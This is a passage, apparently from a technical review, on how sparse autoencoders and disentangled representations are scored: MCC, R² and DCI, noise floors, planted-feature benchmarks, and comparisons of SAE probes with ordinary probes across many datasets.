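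The disentanglement score has the opposite problem. In their tests, it fell close to zero with even moderate mixing, whatever the correlation. The low score correctly shows that the factors are mixed, but it hardly distinguishes an easily reversible mixture from a representation that has lost the factors.

### Lost factors

Joshi and colleagues next took ten independent factors, copied some of them perfectly into codes and left out the rest. R² fell in proportion to the number of factors left out, but the MCC was 1 even when only one factor remained, because their version averages over matched pairs. Dividing by the number of factors instead would give 0.1. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) defines the MCC this way, but assumes that there are as many codes as factors.

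They prove that DCI disentanglement approaches 1 with unlimited data, no matter how many factors are missing, and they report a perfect score with nine of ten factors missing. But when describing the detailed results, they say the score declines steadily as factors disappear.

This conflict may come from how researchers scale the importances. The proof assumes that a lost factor has importances near zero, which is true of lasso weights. Eastwood and colleagues rescale the importances to add up to 1 for each factor, as does much tree software, so a lost factor counts as much as any other. Suppose there are two factors, a and b, and the only code is equal to a. Its raw weights are 1 for a and 0 for b, so D is 1. After rescaling, the code has all the importance for both factors because there is no other code, so D is 0. In either case, the prediction error shows that b is missing, so researchers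 should report it alongside D.

An encoder can leave out a factor without losing information if that factor can be computed from the ones it keeps. When Joshi and colleagues left out a factor that was the cube of another, R² and disentanglement both stayed near 1. But when the omitted factor depended jointly on two others, as voltage is the product of current and resistance, none of the scores they tested accounted for the redundancy. R² and disentanglement were lower, as if the information had been lost.

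Redundant factors can lower the disentanglement score of a perfect encoder. If the factors are a and b = a³ and the codes equal the factors, a tree-based probe can predict either factor from either code. It may divide the importance between the two codes, which makes each code appear to mix both factors.

### More codes than factors

Sparse autoencoders usually have far more latents than anyone has factors to test. With extra codes, the scores can be wrong in both directions.

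Adding more mixed codes can raise the score. When Joshi and colleagues increased the number of linearly mixed codes from 1.5 to 10 per factor, disentanglement rose from about 0.42 to 0.80. A likely reason is that, among many mixtures, some happen to consist almost entirely of one factor. If we add 0.98a + 0.20b and 0.20a + 0.98b to the earlier example, the MCC rises from 0.80 to 0.98, and a probe can rely mostly on the two new codes. One of these codes does track a closely, but a large set of random mixtures would also contain such a code, so the higher score isn't evidence that the encoder learned to separate the factors.

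Splitting a factor across several codes can lower the MCC even when the codes fully recover the factor. Suppose one code equals a when a is positive and zero otherwise, a second equals −a when a is negative and zero otherwise, and two more codes do the same for b. Subtracting the second code from the first recovers a, so R² is 1. D is also 1, because each code concerns only one factor. But the MCC is 0.86, because it matches each factor to a single code. The three chess latents that each detected a third of the knights on f3 split a feature in a similar way.

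Joshi and colleagues tested a similar case by encoding each factor as a sine and a cosine, and then as a growing number of codes that each covered part of its range. The MCC fell from about 0.85 with two codes per factor to 0.65 with ten, while disentanglement stayed near 1. Eastwood and Williams found that trained networks can also produce codes that resemble sines and cosines, in their case of the teapot's horizontal angle.

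The effect of extra codes on R² is less clear. The paper's overview describes R² as robust to them, but its lookup table lists it as not robust. The detailed results support the table, because R² fell sharply when the codes were curved functions of the factors. The paper also describes its R² as linear in one place and nonlinear in another, and the difference matters for curved codes.

### Why noise scores above zero

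Joshi and colleagues also scored codes that were random numbers, unrelated to the factors. Over n samples, the correlation between two unrelated quantities is rarely exactly zero. It typically differs from zero by about 1/√n, or 0.03 for 1,000 samples. But the MCC looks for the best code for each factor, and the best of m chance correlations is much larger:

expected best correlation ≈ √(2 log m / n)

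where log is the natural logarithm. The same calculation gives the best chance cosine between directions in a dictionary, with the number of dimensions in place of n. The formula assumes far more codes than factors, because otherwise the factors compete for the same codes. It gives these floors:

| Codes (m) | Samples (n) | Approximate MCC of noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.04 |
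| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.37 |
| 4,096 | 400 | 0.20 |

With 1,000 codes, an MCC of 0.40 would therefore be strong evidence if there were 10,000 samples, but almost meaningless if there were 100. The last row is about the size of a test that uses a few hundred labelled examples on one layer of a language model.

The floor depends much more on the number of samples than on the number of codes, which enters Joshi and colleagues' formula only through its logarithm. They say that the ratio m/n determines the floor, and that the MCC is unreliable when this ratio exceeds about 0.1, but their formula doesn't support a fixed threshold. The first two rows of the table both have a ratio of 0.1, yet the first floor is more than five times as high as the second.

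Their MCC of 0.83 for pure noise also needs caution. They report it for half as many codes as samples and as many factors as codes. In their comparison, the formula gives 0.48, which corresponds to ten codes and 20 samples. They attribute the gap to the formula being a rough approximation at small sizes. But matching ten noise codes to ten factors over 20 samples should give an average of only about 0.4, so the approximation can't explain a score of 0.83.

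Researchers should therefore measure the floor, instead of relying on a formula or threshold, by shuffling which sample each set of codes belongs to and repeating the whole calculation. Shuffling removes any real relationship between the codes and the factors but keeps the correlations among the codes, which would be lost if the codes were replaced with random numbers.

Another remedy, used in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023), is to choose the matching on one half of the samples and compute the correlations on the other. A code that matched by luck on the first half then has no advantage on the second. With 1,000 noise codes and 1,000 samples, this lowers the expected score from about 0.12 to 0.04.

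R² stayed near zero for noise codes in all of Joshi and colleagues' tests because they fitted the regression on 80% of the samples and scored it on the rest. Without this split, a linear regression on m noise codes and n samples explains about m/n of the variance by chance, or 10% with 100 codes and 1,000 samples. The procedure described in *The Loss Is Not Enough* fits and scores the regression on the same samples, which is safe only when there are many more samples than codes. Even with a split, R² can be unstable when there are few samples. For codes that were curved functions of the factors, its standard deviation was about 0.35 with 50 samples, and Joshi and colleagues advise using at least 500.

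### Choosing a score

Joshi and colleagues consider all three scores reliable when the factors are independent and there are as many codes as factors. They prefer R² when the factors are correlated. When there are more codes than factors, they recommend using several scores together and comparing with a representation that has equal numbers of codes and factors. They also recommend always reporting the score of a random or constant encoder of the same size.

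This advice is incomplete for correlated factors, because R² can't show whether each factor has its own code. Researchers who control the data can often find out by testing the trained network on new data in which the factors vary independently. If the network still computes c₁ and c₂ on this data, its MCC falls from 0.98 back to 0.80. The test works only if the program can generate the unusual combinations, and the network may respond differently to inputs unlike its training data.

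Joshi and colleagues built every representation by hand, so their results show which errors are possible but not how common they are in trained networks. The image encoder with an R² of 96.4% and an MCC of 54.9% shows that at least one of these errors, the confusion between mixed and missing factors, can occur in practice.

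## Planted features in synthetic activations

Researchers also use known features to test whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn what they are supposed to learn. They choose a set of directions, add a few of them together at random to make each activation, train an SAE on the results, and count how many of the planted directions it finds. Each activation is

x = Σ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ

where fᵢ is a direction of length 1, bᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and 0 if it isn't, and cᵢ is the feature's strength. The SAE receives only x. There are usually many more directions than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. The idea that real networks store features this way is the main reason for training SAEs on them.

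### Counting the directions an SAE finds

The recovery of a planted direction is its highest cosine similarity with any learned direction:

recovery(fᵢ) = max over j of cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)

To get a percentage, researchers count the planted directions whose cosine similarity to a learned direction exceeds a threshold, often 0.8. At a cosine of 0.8, the two directions are about 37 degrees apart, and 36% of the learned direction's squared length is orthogonal to the planted direction.

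The percentage of planted directions that count as found depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose four directions have cosine recovery scores of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.45. Then 25% count as found at a threshold of 0.9, 50% at 0.8 and 75% at 0.7. The average score is 0.75, but this measures how closely the directions were recovered, not the percentage found.

The recovery score also depends on the matching rule. A learned direction halfway between two perpendicular planted directions has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, so at a threshold of 0.7 it counts as recovering both, unless the rule lets each learned direction match only one planted direction.

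Dictionary size also affects recovery scores. With one-to-one matching, 4,096 latents can match at most a quarter of 16,384 planted directions, but their average cosine can still be 1 if the average includes only matched pairs. A larger dictionary also produces closer matches by chance. In 100 dimensions, the best of 100 random directions has a cosine of about 0.25 with a given direction, and the best of 3,200 has a cosine of about 0.35.

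### Good reconstruction with the wrong directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones to match the data. In one version of the data, every feature was active equally often. In the other, the frequencies had a long tail, with a few common features and many rare ones.

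They compared four designs that limit the number of active latents in different ways. TopK keeps the 20 largest latents for each input. BatchTopK keeps an average of 20 across a batch, so some inputs get more than others. JumpReLU turns a latent on only when it exceeds a threshold that the SAE learns. Matryoshka trains nested parts of the dictionary, each of which has to reconstruct the activation by itself. The table gives the share of planted directions with a recovery above 0.8, including a Matryoshka figure that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) quote in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*:

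| Design | Equal frequencies | Long-tailed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 of 3,200) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, the three designs that failed still explained about 67% of the variance. With long-tailed frequencies, all four explained about 71%.

A rough calculation shows how an SAE can reconstruct so much with the wrong directions. The best of 3,200 random directions has a cosine of about 0.35 with any given activation, so subtracting the activation's component along it removes 0.35², or 12%, of the squared length. If 20 such steps each removed 12% of what was left, only 8% would remain. Later steps would do somewhat worse, and most SAEs choose their latents all at once instead of one at a time. Even so, directions unrelated to the planted ones could plausibly explain 67% of the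 variance. Korznikov and colleagues also froze parts of SAEs at random values and trained the rest on real activations, as covered later.

They suggest that TopK succeeded because its strict limit allows fewer alternative solutions, but they didn't test this explanation. TopK's success is a little surprising because the true number of active features varies from input to input, typically by four or five, which BatchTopK can follow but TopK can't. BatchTopK could therefore have learned the correct directions, but it learned others.

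Sometimes the activations don't determine the planted directions. If two features are always active together in the same proportion, no method can tell them apart from a single feature that points along their sum. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, set out conditions that rule out such ambiguities. They also prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE finds every planted direction if its training adjusts each latent's bias to control how often that latent is active. The proof applies only to data drawn from the paper's statistical model.

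### Why reconstruction favours frequent features

Whenever a feature is active and the SAE leaves it out, the squared error rises by roughly the square of the feature's strength. On average, ignoring feature i therefore costs

probability that i is active × average squared strength

In Korznikov and colleagues' long-tailed data, these probabilities range from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100, so the most common feature can have 20,000 times as much weight in the objective as the rarest. Their frequency formula implies that the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. An SAE that learned nothing about the other 57% of features would lose almost no explained variance.

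The SAEs found almost only the most frequent features. The Matryoshka SAE found a few more features of moderate frequency but missed some of the most common ones. Frequency can't explain the failures in the other version of the data, where all features were equally important.

### Right directions, wrong firing

An SAE can also learn a feature's direction without accurately detecting when the feature is active. Suppose a feature is active on 20 of 1,000 inputs. If a latent with exactly the right direction fires on those 20 inputs and on 40 others, its cosine similarity is 1, but its precision is 1/3 and its F1 is 0.5. A latent can also fire on the right inputs but have the wrong direction. For example, if we shuffle the learned directions among the latents, every latent still fires on the same inputs, but almost all the directions are wrong.

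*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger benchmark that scores both. It has 16,384 planted feature directions in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features active at a time. Some features are much more common than others, and some tend to occur together. Most belong to small trees in which a feature can be active only when its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because researchers expect real networks to have more features than any SAE has latents.

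To score how well directions are recovered, the benchmark matches latents to features one to one and averages the absolute cosines between their directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this average the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), but the MCC used for known factors compares the values of codes. To score firing, they pair each latent with the feature whose direction is closest and compute the F1 for whether the two are active on the same inputs.

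Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on this benchmark, using five designs and seven limits on the average number of active latents, from 15 to 45. For most designs, F1 peaked and then fell as the limit rose, but the MCC stayed high. A likely reason is that an SAE with a high limit also activates latents whose features are absent, which lowers F1 but doesn't have to change the latents' directions. Consistent with this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that raising the limit improved recall and lowered precision. Choosing the limit by MCC could therefore produce latents that are poor detectors.

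The best F1 in the original benchmark was about 0.88, from a Matryoshka SAE. Supervised linear probes for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because the probes had labels and a separately tuned threshold for each feature, while a latent counted as on whenever it was above zero. But F1 averages over latents, so a feature that no latent tracks doesn't lower the SAE's score.

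The matching pursuit SAE chooses its latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. It explained the most variance of the designs tested but scored poorly on both MCC and F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions so that the planted directions overlapped more, matching pursuit explained more variance even as its MCC and F1 fell, while the other designs explained less. It was apparently using the overlaps to reconstruct activations without learning the planted features.

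### Cosines depend on the coordinates

Rescaling the axes of the activations changes the angles between directions but not which features are active. If we stretch one axis by a factor of 100, most directions turn towards it. Xiao and Wilson (2026) studied this in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* because the final layer of a network amplifies some directions much more than others when it computes the output scores. An SAE trained on those scores concentrates on the amplified directions. If one direction is stretched 100 times as much as another, an error along it adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error as one that was the same size before stretching along the other.

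In their main test, Xiao and Wilson planted 16 directions in eight dimensions, with two active at a time, and then stretched the axes by different amounts. They mapped the directions the SAE learned back to the original coordinates, matched them one to one with the planted ones, and averaged the cosines. The average was 0.913 without stretching and 0.506 when the largest stretch was 100 times the smallest. The stretch is reversible, so the SAE's input contained the same information both times.

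The SAE's score of 0.506 may be close to chance, because 16 random directions in only eight dimensions would also average roughly 0.5 under this kind of matching. It doesn't mean that the SAE found half of the features.

Xiao and Wilson scored firing separately, using F1 to measure how often the SAE activated the correct features. They assigned each latent to a feature on the training examples and kept that assignment when scoring new examples. With the same 100-to-1 ratio, undoing the stretch raised this F1 by 0.41 when the planted features were sparse sums before the stretch, and lowered it by 0.45 when they were sparse sums only in the stretched coordinates. Computing a cosine requires choosing coordinates, and in a real network nobody knows which ones are right.

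### When overlap defeats a linear probe

Linear probes, like SAEs, can miss features that are present by construction. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two nonnegative features share one dimension, so that the activation is h = f₁ − f₂. If both features are rare, they almost never occur together, so a decoder that sets negative numbers to zero can read f₁ from h and f₂ from −h almost perfectly. A linear decoder gets an R² of only 0.5 for each feature if the two are independent and have equal variance.

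Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that researchers often confuse features that a network represents linearly, as sums of directions, with features that a linear probe can access. They are especially concerned with probes that work on familiar combinations of features but fail on new ones.

Three features in a plane are enough to show this. Let their directions be 120 degrees apart, so that they add up to zero, and let two features at a time take values between 0 and 1. The probe has to detect whether z₁ exceeds 0.5, and its training data contain features 1 and 2 together or features 2 and 3 together. A readout that gives the first direction a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0 has to give the third a weight of −1, because the three weights must also add up to zero. It therefore computes

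z₁ − z₃

The probe is always right on the training data, because the readout equals z₁ when z₃ is absent and is never positive when z₁ is absent. But if features 1 and 3 appear together, with z₁ = 0.9 and z₃ = 0.6, the readout is 0.3 and the probe wrongly answers "no". If both values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe misses three quarters of the positive cases. The activation still determines all three features, because each part of the plane can come from only one pair of features.

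Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran larger tests of the same kind. They trained on some combinations of features and tested on others. Besides probes and SAEs, they used sparse coding, a slower method that searches separately for the few directions that best explain each activation. Given the true directions, sparse coding was about 97% accurate on new combinations, even with 10,000 features. When it learned the directions itself, it was 92% accurate with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for linear probes on the activations. With many more features, it failed to learn good directions and was less accurate than the probes.

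SAE latents were no better than the raw activations at any size. Barin-Pacela and colleagues attributed this mainly to the directions the SAEs had learned, because running sparse coding with an SAE's dictionary didn't meaningfully improve recovery. More training data didn't bring the SAEs level with sparse coding either. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, sparse coding's MCC (here the correlation between codes and features) rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 by 1,000 training examples, and the SAEs' MCC remained lower.

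### How much overlap is too much

Projecting an activation onto a feature's direction also picks up a little of every other active feature. If k features of similar strength are active and their directions are random in d dimensions, this interference is typically about √(k/d) of the feature's own contribution. Linear probes are therefore more likely to have trouble as k/d grows.

We can also estimate when sparse coding should work. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' simulations, its success changed sharply at around 2k × log(n/k) dimensions, where n is the number of features and log is the natural logarithm. Applying both estimates to the experiments gives:

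| Setting | Features | Active | Dimensions | Typical interference | Dimensions needed for sparse coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthSAEBench | 16,384 | 34 | 768 | 0.21 | 420 |
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues, small test | 100 | 10 | 47 | 0.46 | 46 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 20 | 100 | 0.45 | 203 |
| Hypothetical language model | 1,000,000 | 100 | 4,096 | 0.16 | 1,842 |

The low interference in SynthSAEBench is consistent with the probes' F1 of 0.974. Korznikov and colleagues' data are much more crowded, with about half the dimensions that sparse coding seems to need. Even someone who knew all 3,200 directions might struggle to tell which 20 were active. TopK's 99.9% recovery therefore does not guarantee that its latents fire when the corresponding features are active.

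The last row is based on an example from Barin-Pacela and colleagues, who conclude that a linear readout would need about 20,000 dimensions, far more than the 4,096 of a typical language model. But that figure comes from a formula that omits constant factors, and the underlying theorem requires one linear map to work for every possible combination of features. On a typical combination, a probe could still distinguish present features from absent ones by a wide margin despite interference of 0.16, so the theorem doesn't show that linear probes usually fail on real networks.

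Barin-Pacela and colleagues couldn't test new combinations on real text, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts. On eight ordinary text-classification tasks with the language model Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8% accuracy, linear probes 95.6% and a TopK SAE 94.6%. These results give no evidence that overlap hides features from linear probes on real text.

### From planted features to real networks

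Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound. Its activations are sparse sums of directions, as SAE designers assume, so a design that fails on them is unlikely to work on a language model. This argument holds only if the synthetic data are easier than real activations in every important respect. Korznikov and colleagues' data may not be, because their directions are so crowded. Their result still proves by example that an SAE can have high explained variance while recovering almost none of the planted features.

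Rankings of SAE designs are harder to transfer. Matryoshka recovered 0.03% of the directions in Korznikov and colleagues' equal-frequency data but had the best MCC and F1 on SynthSAEBench. The two tests used different scores, dictionary sizes and data. Korznikov and colleagues' features are independent, while SynthSAEBench arranges most of its features in trees, which may suit a design that learns general features first.

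Nobody knows which data are more realistic. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched the length of their activations to a layer of the language model Pythia-160m, and chose the amount of overlap they would expect from a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. But they acknowledge not knowing how many features a language model has, how strongly the features are correlated, or whether all of them are single directions. Their benchmark does reproduce several patterns seen in real models, including the advantage of supervised probes over SAEs. This makes it more credible, although the same pattern can have different causes.

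Synthetic data are perhaps most useful for checking the scores that researchers use on real networks. Chanin built an artificial SAE with perfect directions and firing, and scored it on a synthetic version of spurious correlation removal, a benchmark that measures how well switching off latents removes an unwanted cue from a probe. The perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones, which is a serious problem for the benchmark even if real features differ from the synthetic ones.

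A test that applies a small probe to a few latents did better, and its scores generally rose with the MCC. But when the probe could use 16 latents to detect a single planted feature, its accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, even though the SAEs' MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. SAEs with nearly perfect probing scores can therefore differ widely in how well they recover the directions.

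Conclusions about benchmarks can depend on the synthetic data. When Chanin changed properties of the data, such as how often features were active, the rank correlation between spurious correlation removal and the MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10.

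## Sparse autoencoder probes against ordinary probes on 113 datasets

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers can't count how many an SAE has found. They can instead pick a concept for which they have labels, such as whether a message is spam, and test whether the SAE's latents help to classify it. If latents correspond to concepts, a classifier that uses only a few of them should do well. The baseline to beat is an ordinary probe on the full activations, which served as an upper limit in the tests on board positions.

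One-latent probing trains a classifier on the activation of a single latent. In k-sparse probing the classifier gets k latents, often chosen by how much their average activation differs between the two classes:

Δᵢ = |mean of zᵢ over positive examples − mean of zᵢ over negative examples|

Researchers keep only the k latents with the largest Δ and train a logistic regression (the yes/no version of a linear probe) on those latents' activations.

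This rule can pick the wrong latent when k is 1. Suppose latent A is 1 on every positive example and 0 on every negative one, while latent B varies between 0 and 20 and averages 11 on the positives and 9 on the negatives. A separates the classes perfectly, but its Δ is 1 and B's is 2, so the rule picks B. With k = 16, both would probably be selected, and the regression could then rely on A. One-latent tests therefore usually fit a separate classifier to each of many latents and keep the best.

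### Beating single activation entries

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, ran an early test of this kind at OpenAI. They collected 61 yes/no classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or identifying a language. For each task they fitted a one-latent classifier to every latent and recorded the lowest error:

min over i, w, b of −E[y log σ(wzᵢ + b) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(wzᵢ + b))]

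Here y is the label (1 or 0), σ turns a number into a probability, and zᵢ is the latent's value before the SAE sets most latents to zero. On GPT-2 Small, TopK SAEs generally did better than older ReLU SAEs, and both did much better than the best single entry of the raw activation. SAEs trained on GPT-4 also did better than single entries, and their scores improved during training even though their training used no labels.

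Single entries are a weak baseline, because there is no particular reason for a network to store a concept in one entry. If a concept were spread evenly over all 768 entries of GPT-2 Small's activations, its direction would have a cosine of only 0.04 with each entry, yet a linear probe could read it perfectly. The SAE also has more candidates. For a concept with a random direction, the best of 768 entries has a cosine of about 0.12, and the best of 32,768 random directions has a cosine of about 0.16. Even an untrained dictionary could therefore do slightly better than single entries.

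A logistic regression on the whole activation is a much stronger baseline. Before the zeroing step, each latent is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so the regression could reproduce any of Gao and colleagues' one-latent classifiers. Random baselines also matter, since Korznikov and colleagues got an average sparse probing score of 0.72 with trained SAEs and 0.69 with partly random ones.

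### Adding SAE probes to a practitioner's methods

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes with ordinary probes on 113 yes/no datasets. The tasks range from easy ones, such as spotting the phrase "living room", to hard ones, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. For each text, the researchers took the activation at the last token (a word or piece of a word) from layer 20 of the language model Gemma-2-9B. They used publicly available SAEs for that layer.

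The researchers expected SAE probes to do worse than ordinary probes when data were plentiful, because an SAE discards some of the activation. They hoped SAE probes would do better in harder conditions. With only 20 training examples, for instance, a linear probe on the 3,584 entries of Gemma's activation can fit even random labels, while a probe restricted to 16 meaningful latents is much less able to overfit.

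As baselines they trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations:

- logistic regression with a penalty on large weights
- logistic regression on up to 100 principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most
- nearest neighbours, which gives a text the label of the most similar training texts
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a multilayer probe with one to three hidden layers

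Kantamneni and colleagues chose among ten settings for each method, using a procedure that depended on the number of examples. With more than 128, they held back 20% for validation. With 13 to 128, they used six-fold cross-validation, validating on a different sixth of the examples each time and training on the rest. With 4 to 12, they held out two examples at a time. With two or three, they had to choose using the same examples they trained on.

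Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on 16 or 128 latents from an SAE with about 16,000, 131,000 or one million latents. Kantamneni and colleagues chose these SAEs partly by their test scores under ordinary conditions, which gave the SAE probes a slight advantage.

They scored every probe by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing therefore gives an AUC of 0.5, no matter how rare the positive class is.

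To measure what SAE probes add, Kantamneni and colleagues compared two imaginary practitioners. One has a quiver containing only the five ordinary methods, and the other has the same quiver plus the SAE probes. Each picks the method with the best validation AUC and uses it on the test set:

gain = test AUC of the pick with SAE probes − test AUC of the pick without them

Suppose the best ordinary method has a validation AUC of 0.90 and a test AUC of 0.89, and an SAE probe has 0.91 and 0.86. The second practitioner switches to the SAE probe and loses 0.03 in test AUC. If the researchers had instead reported the best test score in each quiver, adding SAE probes could never have lowered the result, and every lucky test score would have counted as a gain. In their blog post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels recall making this mistake. SAE probes seemed to win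 on some very noisy datasets until they chose methods by validation score.

The quiver needs validation data that resemble the test data. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression in the tests with wrong labels and shifted test data.

| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing: up to 1,024 balanced examples | Quiver | Slightly lower average AUC |
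| Few examples | 20 training sizes, from 2 to 1,024 | Quiver | No meaningful average gain at any size |
| Unbalanced classes | 19 shares of positive examples, from 5% to 95% | Quiver | No meaningful average gain at any share |
| Wrong labels | 11 shares of flipped training labels, from 0 to 50% | Direct | No meaningful average gain at any share |
| Shifted test data | 8 datasets with 300 shifted examples each | Direct | Often lower AUC |

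Under standard conditions, validation picked an SAE probe on only 14 of the 113 datasets. The gain was exactly zero on the other 99, so the average could hardly move. The quiver tests whether having an SAE improves one's classifiers in practice, but it is a poor measure of how much the two kinds of probe differ in performance. Still, the negative result doesn't come from this design, because the best SAE probe also had a lower average than the best baseline in every condition when Kantamneni and colleagues compared them directly.

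With very few examples, nearly every method had a perfect validation score, and the tie-breaking rule favoured SAE probes. The second practitioner therefore used an SAE probe on most datasets but gained nothing on average, even though the argument for sparse probes had seemed strongest when examples were scarce.

Kantamneni and colleagues repeated all but the shifted-data test on Llama-3.1-8B and got the same overall result. On Gemma-2-2B, they compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend that wasn't statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports a newer design that clearly beats older ones at sparse probing on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, but beats them only marginally on the 113 datasets.

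The same latent had an AUC of at least 0.988 on four of the datasets, including three for classifying news stories by topic, apparently because it responded to the length of the text. Any decent probe can score almost perfectly on these datasets without detecting the intended feature, so they can't show which method is better. A classifier trained only on text length would be a useful baseline.

### A latent that only knows English

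To create shifted test data, Kantamneni and colleagues translated some texts, replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and used harder versions of two standard language tests. The "living room" task shows one way a sparse probe can fail. A single latent detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.999, but scored only 0.64 on French translations. Among translations of the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English and inactive on the French. From the English score alone, one might have concluded that the latent represented living rooms in general.

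The sparse probes might also have failed because they included irrelevant latents. To test this, Kantamneni and colleagues had one language model describe the top eight latents for each of three tasks and another rank the descriptions by relevance. Cutting the probe from eight latents to the most relevant one raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a task on matching questions with answers. For recognising politicians, the same cut apparently lowered the AUC by 0.077, since the paper calls the change an increase but concludes that the task needs all eight latents. The two gains were much smaller than the loss from shifting the data, so irrelevant latents explain little of the failure.

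The descriptions also didn't reliably indicate which latents would perform well. For "living room", the latent ranked last of the eight, described as being about laboratory equipment, had the highest AUC on French text.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, found a similar pattern. They trained probes to detect requests with harmful intent, then tested them on other datasets and on unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The linear probe was nearly perfect on this new data as well as on familiar data, although the team had expected it to pick up accidental patterns in the training data and generalise worse than a sparse probe. Sparse probes with at least five latents were also nearly perfect on familiar data, but their performance dropped more on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat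 conversations narrowed the gap but did not close it.

### Finding faulty data

Kantamneni and colleagues got their most promising results for SAEs by examining the latents. In CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, one latent with an AUC of 0.76 was active on ungrammatical text. It was also active on some sentences labelled grammatical, many of which looked ungrammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." The majority vote of three large language models differed from the labels on 25% of 1,000 sentences.

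Kantamneni and colleagues then tried the same search with logistic regression. They looked at the sentences labeled grammatical that it most confidently classified as ungrammatical. Several are clearly wrong, including the one about tobacco, so finding the faulty labels didn't require an SAE.

The latent still did considerably better than logistic regression on the sentences where the vote disagreed with the label. But both had about the same accuracy over all sentences, so the latent must have made more mistakes where the labels were correct, which makes the result less impressive. For example, if a quarter of the labels are wrong, a classifier that is right on 90% of the correctly labelled sentences and 30% of the mislabelled ones scores 75% overall, and so does one that is right on 80% and 60%. The vote may also be too strict, since native speakers disagreed with only 13% of the labels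 in an earlier check.

A second dataset contains texts labelled as written by ChatGPT or by a person. One latent had an AUC of 0.82 on this task but responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space, so a probe on the last token could do well without detecting anything about style. Kantamneni and colleagues also found this cue with logistic regression. When they ran the trained classifier over more than 2.5 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation.

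The SAE still had a practical advantage. Kantamneni and Engels found the problems much more easily with it because a public website already offered descriptions and examples for each latent. They also suspect that examining a plain probe would miss cues that were only second or third in importance. A question-mark latent similarly helped Smith and colleagues notice that only their harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and similar cues before training any probes, so the linear probe in their comparison also benefited from the SAE.

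### Reading features spread over several tokens

The last token's activation may hold little trace of some features, such as a weapon mentioned once near the beginning of a long text. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that SAE probes using each latent's maximum over all tokens slightly outperformed ordinary probes using each activation entry's maximum over all tokens.

Taking the maximum over tokens suits latents better than entries of the activation vector. A latent is zero on most tokens, so its maximum shows whether its pattern appeared anywhere in the text. Entries are rarely meaningful on their own, and their maxima can come from different tokens. For example, two tokens with activations (5, 0) and (0, 5) give (5, 5), which matches neither token's activations.

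Kantamneni and colleagues built a better baseline, an attention-pooled probe, which learns both where to look and what to look for:

score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v), with aₜ = softmax(xₜ · q)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t. The learned vector q decides how much weight aₜ each token gets, and v reads the feature from the activations. The results were as follows:

| SAE probes | Baselines | SAE probes win |
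|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or maximum, by validation | Last token or attention-pooled, by validation | 8.7% |

The better baseline removed more than half of the apparent gain, though 8.7% is still above 2.2%. These percentages come from small counts. The paper reports using 60 datasets, but the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46.

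Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported better results for SAE probes using pooled latents rounded to on or off, but their ordinary probes used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues rounded latents the same way, the SAE probes got worse. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that the positive and negative findings needn't contradict each other, because the studies differ in how they pool tokens, select latents and build baselines. It calls for a study that holds the model, layer, data and tuning effort fixed and varies these choices one at a time.

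### Objections to the contest

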